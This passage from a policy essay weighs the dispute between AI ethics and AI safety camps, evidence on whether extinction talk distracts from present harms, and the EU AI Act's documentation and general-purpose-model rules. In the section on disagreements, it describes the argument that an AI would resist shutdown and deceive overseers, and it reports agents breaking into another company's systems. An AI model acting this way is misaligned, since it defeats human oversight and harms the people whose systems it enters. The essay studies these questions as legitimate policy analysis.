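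Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published their reply on 31 March. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had recommended themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They rejected the talk of "powerful digital minds" and the suggestion that society would have to adapt to whatever disruption AI caused. They argued that companies were choosing to build ever larger models for profit and could be made to choose differently. They traced FLI's priorities to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru later included longtermism in the group of ideologies she calls TESCREAL.

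The four authors named three dangers they considered more pressing: companies that exploit workers and take data without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asked regulators to focus on "transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices". Companies would have to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

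FLI and its critics therefore wanted some of the same laws. FLI responded that it took discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers seriously, and thanked the people who studied these problems. But FLI made no demands in its letter about data workers' pay or biased decisions, so the critics had reason to feel that it had used their authority without adopting their priorities.

The critics gave policymakers different advice. Tech Policy Press' *AI researchers executives call for pause on training new systems* reported that Alex Engler, a fellow at Brookings, thought the letter's hypothetical dangers were unrealistic but strongly endorsed outside audits of large models. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported that Bender also liked some of the proposals but urged policymakers not to waste time on "the fantasies of the techbros". She told them to listen to people who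 study how companies and governments use technology to concentrate power. Engler's advice was more useful to an official drafting a bill, because it supported a good proposal while rejecting the letter's weak argument for it.

### The extinction statement and Hanna and Bender's answer

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. Its brevity helped to attract them. Unlike the pause letter, which had asked companies to stop doing something, the statement required no promises from the company heads who signed it.

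In a July 2023 YouGov poll that used the same wording, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement too, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. These figures don't show how people would rank extinction against other problems, because nobody asked them to make trade-offs.

Hanna and Bender answered that August in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They described wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their staff. They also described traumatic, badly paid work labelling toxic text, and studios that hoped to hire writers piecemeal to fix machine-written scripts. In their view, talk of extinction had helped AI companies get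 away with "toothless" voluntary commitments at the White House that summer.

Hanna and Bender told policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed research and to distrust reports from corporate labs, many of which they called junk science. One of their examples was OpenAI's claim that its models could solve problems absent from their training data. Outsiders could not test this because OpenAI would not describe the data. Their complaint about secrecy was fair in 2023, although AI has since proved theorems that nobody had proved before. They also said that the models could not reason, and this claim made their evidence of present harms easier to dismiss.

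### Three claims that evidence can test

The print edition of the magazine gave the article a blunter title, "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". That could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence:

1. **Public concern.** People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. Researchers can test this by showing some people stories about extinction and comparing their answers with those of people who saw none.
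2. **Money and research.** Funders and scholars abandon present harms for existential risk. Grant records and publications from before and after 2023 would help, together with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.
3. **Legislation.** Lawmakers and regulators spend time and budgets on hypothetical dangers and do less about actual ones. The best evidence would come from hearing schedules, staff assignments and enforcement budgets, or from a bill that failed because its committee was busy with existential risk.

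All three claims depend on the assumption that one worry about AI displaces another. It might instead displace something unrelated, as when a senator spends an hour reading about rogue AI that would otherwise have gone to farm subsidies. One worry might also strengthen another, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. Someone who comes to see AI companies as reckless may well support more regulation of every kind.

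*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest philosophical examination of the argument. Swoboda and colleagues break it into supposed effects of extinction talk, such as more investment and more influence for technology executives. They ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it and whether it distracts anyone. Investment in generative AI, for instance, grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, even though they played risks down. The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

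One of them, Risto Uuk, works at FLI, and some of their evidence is thin. To show that companies care about present harms, they mention that Google's chief executive called historically inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and that Google took the feature offline. But a company can withdraw an embarrassing product and still prefer that legislators discuss the distant future.

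### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public opinion. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like *The New York Times*. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

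People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the third, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

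One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. In the third experiment, which was larger, they asked every participant about every kind of harm. The difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. The reported figures imply a margin of error that rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points, so if the headlines distracted people at all, the effect was small.

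The experiments can't show the effect of years of such headlines, since participants read five and answered straight away. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, while a committee with little time or a regulator with few investigators has to choose among them. Hoes described the finding carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

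Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. Messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raise more concern. Newspapers still cover everyday harms despite the talk of extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which compares coverage across countries and political leanings, reports particular emphasis on socioeconomic and environmental risks.

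### Money and research

Swoboda and colleagues draw much of their evidence on funding from data that Grunewald, who works in AI governance, collected on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021. In August 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, it gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. DAIR's later grants also suggest that its funders are still interested.

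Grunewald also compared Google searches from before, during and after the alarm of spring 2023. Searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose, and searches for most of the leading critics rose or held roughly steady. He then estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for other topics, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations, those for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3, and those for copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

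These data refute the idea that the critics' support collapsed in 2023, but show little else. ChatGPT had made the whole subject popular, and a simple statistical model can't fully separate its influence from that of the extinction warnings. Foundations take months to approve grants, so they may have decided on some of the August grants before the pause letter. The critics' income and fame might also have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grunewald acknowledged that each piece of evidence was weak, and that his own work was closer to the safety side.

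In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used software to compare the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers up to July 2025, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety labs and researchers. The two sets became more alike over time, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. If existential risk were drawing ethics researchers away from their subject, we would expect ethics papers to have become more like safety papers instead. Discrimination and exclusion remained by far the most common concern in the ethics papers.

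Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. Their method also can't show whether researchers moved from one field to the other, or whether young scholars who would once have studied discrimination now choose safety because it pays better. Tracking individual careers and salaries would answer those questions more directly.

### Lawmakers' time and budgets

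The claim about legislation matters most for policy, and neither side has good evidence on it. Sarah Myers West, who ran AI Now, said in 2023 that the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", according to the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. She was probably right that lawmakers needed to act on present harms, but the letter could only have distracted them if they would otherwise have acted.

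Swoboda and colleagues reply with two American examples. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems that might do as much damage. So politicians can hear about extinction and still act on present harms. But the catastrophic-risk bill took up months of legislators' and lobbyists' time before the veto, and nobody knows how they would otherwise have used that time. The British government's 2023 AI summit did concentrate on extreme risks, which Swoboda and colleagues defend by arguing that international meetings suit global problems.

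*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that extinction talk does not distract individuals. It leaves open how such talk affects official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

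To settle the question, researchers would need to study institutions rather than individual readers. They could check several years of hearing transcripts, job advertisements and enforcement records in a dozen countries to see whether work on discrimination or labour fell most where talk of extinction rose most. Until someone does this, a critic who wants a legislature to act on wrongful arrests would do better to describe the arrests than to claim that talk of extinction has pushed them off the agenda.

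### Disagreements of fact, value and trust

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2022 that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had then learned that the two communities "despise each other" (Häggström 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*). *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas 2023) maps the several kinds of disagreement between them, which people often try to settle with the wrong kind of argument.

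The main factual disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control. People who fear this usually start from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what we want. Whatever goal the machine ends up with, it will be more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, acquires resources and stops anyone from changing the goal, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. If AI systems also help design better ones, their successors may become capable enough to resist successfully.

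Sceptics dispute different parts of this argument. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examines each step of it, from rapid self-improvement to lethal misalignment. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that one can imagine a doomsday computer and advises people not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people can stop before they build a superintelligent system, but might fail to stop it once it is built, because it could deceive or persuade anyone who tried to shut it down. They add that pausing development would be one way to follow Pinker's advice.

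Grunewald came to think that the size of the risk mattered far more than whether extinction talk was a distraction. People who agreed about the size of the risk would have little reason to argue about whether it deserved attention. That size is a question of fact, so new evidence can change minds about it. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, they came nowhere near threatening humanity, but the break-in made it harder to call loss of control imaginary.

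People would still disagree about values even if they agreed on the facts. Bristow and colleagues associate AI safety mainly with utilitarian values, which favour helping the greatest number of people, including future generations. They associate AI ethics with giving priority to the worst off. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would certainly save the lives of 500 people in poor neighbourhoods whom a faulty medical system would otherwise fail. The second would have a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill ten million people, so it would save 1,000 lives on average but most likely save nobody. Someone who counts expected deaths will choose the second, but someone who thinks a state owes most to people it is already failing may choose the first without misjudging the probabilities.

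The dispute is also about trust. Critics suspect that companies welcome talk of extinction because it makes their products seem powerful, impresses investors and recruits, and encourages governments to defer to engineers. Safety researchers resent being accused of fearmongering, or of following a corrupt ideology, when they are warning of what they believe is a serious danger. Some critics have seen colleagues dismiss their concerns as pet issues, or have been punished at work for raising them. According to Bristow and colleagues, some critics want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers could easily concede this, because companies can benefit from a claim that is true.

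Dividing everyone into two camps also exaggerates the disagreement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% chose, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Some of these risks, including cyberattacks, could concern either camp.

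### Joint work and policies that serve both sides

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that AI safety and ethics researchers begin with problems they already share, without first trying to merge their communities or philosophies. Both groups want to know why a model produced a particular result. Ethics researchers want someone refused a bank loan to get an explanation she can act on, while safety researchers want to find out whether a model is hiding something. Both also complain about misleading benchmarks, secrecy over training data and weak governance. They often work on these problems separately, on what Roytburg and Miller call two largely parallel tracks in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

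The label "AI safety" can get in the way of joint work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that safety researchers may think of their field broadly, but that they and governance bodies apply the term more narrowly in practice. They leave out research on bias and misinformation, for example. Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments assign different risks to different departments, so that neither side has to defeat the other to get attention. They also want people to say openly when they agree with the other side, because a reader who distrusts FLI may listen to an FLI critic who supports its position on audits.

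Some joint campaigns already exist. In October 2023 FLI and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a letter proposing three American policies to address both present and future harms. Researchers from different camps have also called for a "safe harbour" for independent evaluation, which would stop companies from suspending or suing people who test their models in good faith.

Liability, outside audits and incident reporting could serve both sides, although each works better for some harms than for others. Liability makes a company pay when its product hurts someone, which gives it a reason to be careful. It works well for harms such as a wrong diagnosis or an AI agent damaging a hospital's network. It works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. Compulsory insurance would help a little,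 since insurers would want evidence of safety before selling a policy.

Audits for bias and audits for dangerous abilities require different access. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only photographs and access to products already on sale. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help make a pathogen needs to test it before release, often with its safeguards off, and may have to keep the results secret. One law could give both kinds of auditor a right of access and protect them from retaliation. They would still compete for money and skilled staff, so lawmakers who want both kinds of audit should fund them separately.

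The usefulness of incident reporting depends on what counts as an incident. If a law covers only events that kill many people, regulators will never hear about a wrongful arrest, but if it covers every wrong answer from a chatbot, staff may miss a break-in among millions of trivial reports. A sensible compromise would require immediate reports of serious security failures and regular summaries of discrimination complaints, and would publish as much of both as possible. These records would help regulators notice faulty systems sooner and give both camps better evidence about which dangers are growing.

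Swoboda and colleagues discuss a more ambitious claim, that reducing ordinary human failings, such as recklessness and bad regulation, would also remove most existential risk. They agree that this would prevent many serious harms, but argue that people may need to study how AI could escape control to know which failings matter most. Some choices will still divide the two sides, such as whether governments should restrict the release of models that anyone can download. Governments will have to weigh the benefit of letting academics examine these models for bias without asking permission against the risk that criminals will remove the safeguards.

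## Documentation duties and general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reflects the critics' ideas more clearly than any other major law. It requires companies to document their training data and, for some systems, to report accuracy for particular groups of people, much as Gebru, Mitchell and Bender had proposed in 2018. It also places duties on developers of what it calls general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Gebru had campaigned for such duties. But the EU postponed the rules that do most about present harms such as biased hiring, and they had not taken effect by late 2026.

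### Datasheets, model cards and data statements

In 2018 a company could easily train a hiring tool on a dataset without knowing where the data came from or whom it left out. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed a remedy from the electronics industry, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. The paper lists more than 50 questions for dataset makers, covering why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and who will distribute and maintain it. The more pointed questions include whether the people in the data consented and how much the crowdworkers earned.

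Gebru and colleagues tried their datasheet questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the other questions. The researchers wanted people to fill in datasheets by hand because the work might make them reconsider what they were collecting. They did not offer a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains, so a reader still has to trust whoever filled it in.

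*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), whose team included Gebru and Raji, proposed similar documentation for trained models. A model card is a one- or two-page record of what a model is for, what it is not for, and how it performed in tests. The results should appear separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, the paper cites a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges pointed out that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories, but they overlooked that the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men.

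Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, worried about developers who use one population's language to build technology for another. They wanted developers to publish a data statement with each language dataset, recording why they chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts contain, and who wrote and labelled them. If a speech recogniser's data statement lists only Californian English, a hospital in Glasgow has a reason to test the recogniser before buying it.

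The Gender Shades audit and GPT-2's training text supply enough facts to fill in part of each document.

| Document | Heading | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet for the Gender Shades photographs | Motivation | To test gender classifiers on a set with enough darker-skinned women |
| | Composition | 1,270 official portraits from three African and three European parliaments |
| | Labelling | Three people labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist had the final say on skin type |
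| | Unsuitable uses | Estimating accuracy on dark or blurred snapshots |
| Model card for IBM's 2017 gender classifier | Intended use | Labelling a face male or female |
| | Out-of-scope use | Confirming who somebody is |
| | Errors by group | Darker-skinned women 34.7%, darker-skinned men 12.0%, lighter-skinned women 7.1%, lighter-skinned men 0.3% |
| Data statement for GPT-2's training text | Curation rationale | Web pages that Reddit users had linked to |
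| | Language variety | Mostly English, varieties unrecorded |
| | Writers | Unknown, though most of the American Reddit users who could choose pages were men |

Even an entry that reads "unknown" is useful, because it shows a buyer what to test. IBM's card would have given its customers in 2017 the figures that Buolamwini and Gebru had to find themselves.

The methods spread quickly. Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying out datasheets by 2020, and Hugging Face displays a model's card, if it has one, on the model's page. But when Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face in 2024, they found that developers were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that collected 101,843 test results for 5,816 models, and reports systematic gaps in what developers disclose.

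The templates are also out of date. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that Mitchell's team designed model cards before today's general-purpose models existed and did not include a separate section for safety tests. Leading developers now publish "system cards" of a hundred pages or more, with long sections on dangerous abilities.

### What the Act requires

Under the Act, AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place are high-risk, and their providers, usually the companies that develop them, must keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the required contents, which include "data requirements in terms of datasheets". A separate list for developers of general-purpose models appears on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page.

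| Information | High-risk systems (Annex IV) | General-purpose models (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Source and selection of training data | Required | Required |
| Labelling and cleaning | Required | Required as "curation methodologies" |
| Checks for bias | Tests for potentially discriminatory impacts | Methods to detect bias in the data, where applicable |
| Accuracy for particular groups | Required | Not listed |
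| Energy use | Not listed | Required, but may be an estimate |
| Consent of people in the data, pay of data workers | Not listed | Not listed |

The Act therefore requires developers to document much of what Gebru's team asked about how they prepare data, but little of what it asked about how they treat people. Only the rules for high-risk systems include the main idea of model cards, which is to report results separately for different groups. Developers of general-purpose models must document their evaluation results, but Annex XI does not require them to report those results by race or sex.

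Article 53, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires developers of general-purpose models to give their full documentation to the authorities on request and a shorter version to companies that build on their models. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped that people affected by a model could use its model card to seek redress, but people can't use a confidential file that way.

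The energy rule has the same weakness. Bender and her co-authors wanted developers to report energy use, and the Act now requires this, but a county deciding whether to host a data centre has no right to see the figure. The Commission has since consulted on how to measure energy across a model's life, including its everyday use, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The results may lead to an energy label that buyers could see.

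### How much the Act owes to the research

The word "datasheets" is the best evidence that the Act drew on Gebru's work. It appeared in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, three years after her draft began to circulate. The items that follow it in Annex IV, from the origin of the data to labelling and cleaning, closely match her team's questions. Engineers had long used the word for components, but applying it to training data was new in 2018. The term then became common in policy work. Access Now's *Human Rights Implications of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2022), for example, lists datasheets and model cards among the standard ways to reduce risk. *TechOps* (2025), which offers templates for complying with the Act, cites both papers.

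In its *Impact Assessment* (2021), the European Commission credits other sources, saying that the proposal built on the work of a 52-member expert group, whose checklist for trustworthy AI more than 350 organisations had tried out. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed other regulatory models for the Commission, including a Canadian directive on automated decisions and a German proposal for five levels of risk. For decades, EU product law had also required makers of machines and medical devices to keep a technical file.

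The public summary originated separately, in the European Parliament's 2023 proposal for a summary of copyrighted training material. Its strongest supporters were publishers, musicians and writers. The summary can help a novelist find out whether a developer scraped a site that hosts her books, but it will not show which English speakers' writing the model was trained on.

The Act would very probably have required documentation even if Gebru, Mitchell and Bender had never written about the subject, though its rules on training data would probably have been vaguer. This influence is modest, but it is easier to trace than any effect of the critics' testimony or public letters.

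### Who should answer for a general-purpose model?

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, so the developer of a general-purpose model had few duties unless it adapted the model for a high-risk use itself. This approach had a reasonable basis, since Renda and colleagues had concluded that the risks of AI depend heavily on context and use.

Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use, rather than on the model's developer, *TIME* reported in June 2023. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed to cover developers but left the details to the Commission. The Council's version also exempted developers whose instructions ruled out high-risk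 uses.

In April 2023 AI Now published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), a policy brief that Gebru and Hanna wrote with Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now and four others. They argued that:

- Some faults arise during training and reach every product built on the model. A model may repeat hateful text about minorities, or phone numbers and medical records that it has memorised.
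- Only the developer can examine the training data and the design. The hospital or bank that rents the model cannot.
- If all the duties fall on users, a large developer profits from each product while smaller companies carry the responsibility.
- A disclaimer protects nobody. Privacy notices have shown how little boilerplate tells people.
- The law should cover more than chatbots, including image recognition and statistical models that a government might adapt to allocate welfare benefits.
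- Lawmakers should not write narrow benchmarks into the law, because a high average score can hide much worse results for women or racial minorities.

The argument about access is the strongest. Suppose a bank builds a loan adviser on a model rented from a developer. The bank can check whether the adviser treats applicants with foreign names worse, but it cannot find out what text the model was trained on. The developer can examine the training text, but it has neither the bank's applicants nor its lending rules. Each needs duties that fit what it can see and change. Kak, Gebru and the others accepted this, and wanted users to be responsible for the setting in which they used a model. They went too far in claiming that only changes to the model could address faults that arise in training. The bank could, for example, block replies that contain phone numbers without changing the model.

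Industry's public reply was mostly about cost and competition. In a June 2023 letter, executives of more than 150 European companies, including Siemens and Renault, warned that the draft would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Ahlgren also reported the letter in *EU rules on AI must do more to protect human rights*. The Commission had estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and that a formal assessment would add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. But that estimate dated from 2021, when the proposal largely left out general-purpose models.

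The most serious challenge came in November 2023 from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. They proposed that developers of large models regulate themselves under a code of conduct, at first without penalties. Only a model card would have been compulsory. Mitchell's team had designed the card to inform buyers and regulators, but the three governments offered it as a substitute for binding rules. They could do so because a card takes a company little effort and commits it to almost nothing beyond describing its product.

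Negotiators rejected the idea that December and wrote duties for developers into the law. The brief may have helped, but the Council had acted four months before it, and Parliament was already considering similar rules. Myers West herself told NBC that attention to generative AI had made the issue more visible (NBC Washington, *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*).

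People who worry about existential risk were also pushing for regulation of general-purpose AI. The brief had 57 signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, including Dan Hendrycks and several researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Days after it appeared, 12 members of the European Parliament called for rules on powerful general-purpose AI, as SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported. They were responding to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which Gebru had condemned. Alarm about future AI seems to have helped her get a rule she wanted here, which complicates the distraction argument.

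### Two tiers of duties

Every developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must write the documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Developers who release a model freely, along with its weights (the numbers it learned in training), are exempt from the first two duties.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, and they cannot use the exemption for free models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the European Commission's *Article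 51* page. The Commission can also designate a model that used less, and must update the threshold as technology changes.

A common estimate of the computing that training takes is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version trained on a similar amount of text and comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold.

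The training threshold is convenient because a company can calculate the total computing before it starts training. It is only a rough measure of danger, and it is nearly useless for measuring unfairness. IBM's gender classifier would have needed a tiny fraction of the threshold, but it misclassified a third of darker-skinned women.

The basic tier mostly reflects the concerns of AI ethics, along with those of copyright holders and of companies that need to know what they are building on. The stricter tier is harder to assign to one group. Recital 110 in the Act's preamble lists major accidents and discriminatory content in the same sentence, and later lists models that copy themselves immediately before harmful bias (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*). *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) had recommended that policymakers consider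 this whole range together, from unreliable products to misuse and systemic risks.

In practice the stricter tier has become mainly a set of AI safety rules. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply and names four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among the four, although developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This focus on safety is close to what the Future of Life Institute asked for in *AI Act Trilogues* (2023). The institute wanted the law to cover systems that can plan far ahead or act in the world, for example by creating dangerous chemicals.

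Musk's xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. It still had to meet the law's documentation requirements by other means. One company's choice is weak evidence, but it fits the critics' suspicion that some developers would rather discuss catastrophic risks than their training data.

The rules also fall short of some of the brief's recommendations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. That excludes the welfare and health models the brief warned about. The disclaimer also survives in a limited form, because a company that clearly states that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one need not give documentation to a customer who does so anyway.

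### Enforcement in 2026 and the postponed duties

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

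The duties for hiring, credit, education and policing were due to begin on the same day in 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the law postponed the duties from August 2027 to August 2028.

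The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify business regulation, not because of fears about extinction. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and the Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The general-purpose rules were easier to start on time because they apply to far fewer companies and a code of practice already existed.

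The delay will also matter after December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos, which sells compliance software. A company could start selling a tool that ranks job applicants in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to document how well it works for women. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. The exemption was in the original Act, but the Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it.

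People whom these systems treat unfairly still have some protection. EU law already forbids discrimination in hiring, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data protection law can limit automated credit scoring. But a rejected applicant has to show that something went wrong, and the employer and its supplier hold the evidence. The Commission wrote in 2021 that documentation would be important for enforcing fundamental rights in court. During the delay, rejected applicants keep their rights but may have no practical way of using them.

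The critics should welcome some parts of the Omnibus. From 2 December 2026, it bans apps that make fake nude images of people, a harm that Bender and Hanna had described. It also gives companies a wider legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Gebru's team had noted in the datasheets paper that finding bias often requires knowing people's race or sex, which data protection can prevent developers from recording. A bank now has a better chance of lawfully finding out whether its software underrates applicants from one ethnic group.

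On balance, the delay is a serious setback for anyone who puts present harms first. In December 2026 the Commission can fine the developer of a leading model for failing to assess whether it helps people build weapons, but nobody can yet use the Act to fine the maker of a hiring tool for failing to report its accuracy for women or older workers. Both rules are sensible, but the one not yet in force is the Act's closest equivalent to the Gender Shades audit.

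Public bodies can demand this documentation before the Act's rules take effect. A city or hospital can refuse to buy a system unless the supplier provides the information listed in Annex IV, including the system's accuracy for each group it will affect. The buyer can then publish what it receives, which would tell the public more than the Act requires companies to disclose to them.

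## Who was heard in the US Congress and the states

The United States has nothing like the EU's AI Act. From 2023, Congress invited several critics to explain how AI was affecting people, but by December 2026 it had legislated very little on the harms they described. State legislatures, unions and residents who objected to data centres had achieved much more, usually with little help from the critics.

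### The Insight Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with AI. That autumn he and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine private "AI Insight Forums".

The first, on 13 September, had 22 guests, whom VentureBeat listed in advance. Ten worked for technology companies that they led or had co-founded, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai. Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt had run Microsoft and Google, and two more guests led trade associations for aerospace and film. The remaining eight were three union presidents, two leaders of civil rights groups, the technology campaigner Tristan Harris, and two researchers who study AI's present harms, Raji and Rumman Chowdhury. Chowdhury had led a team at Twitter that looked for bias in the site's algorithms, until Musk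 bought the company in 2022 and dismissed the team.

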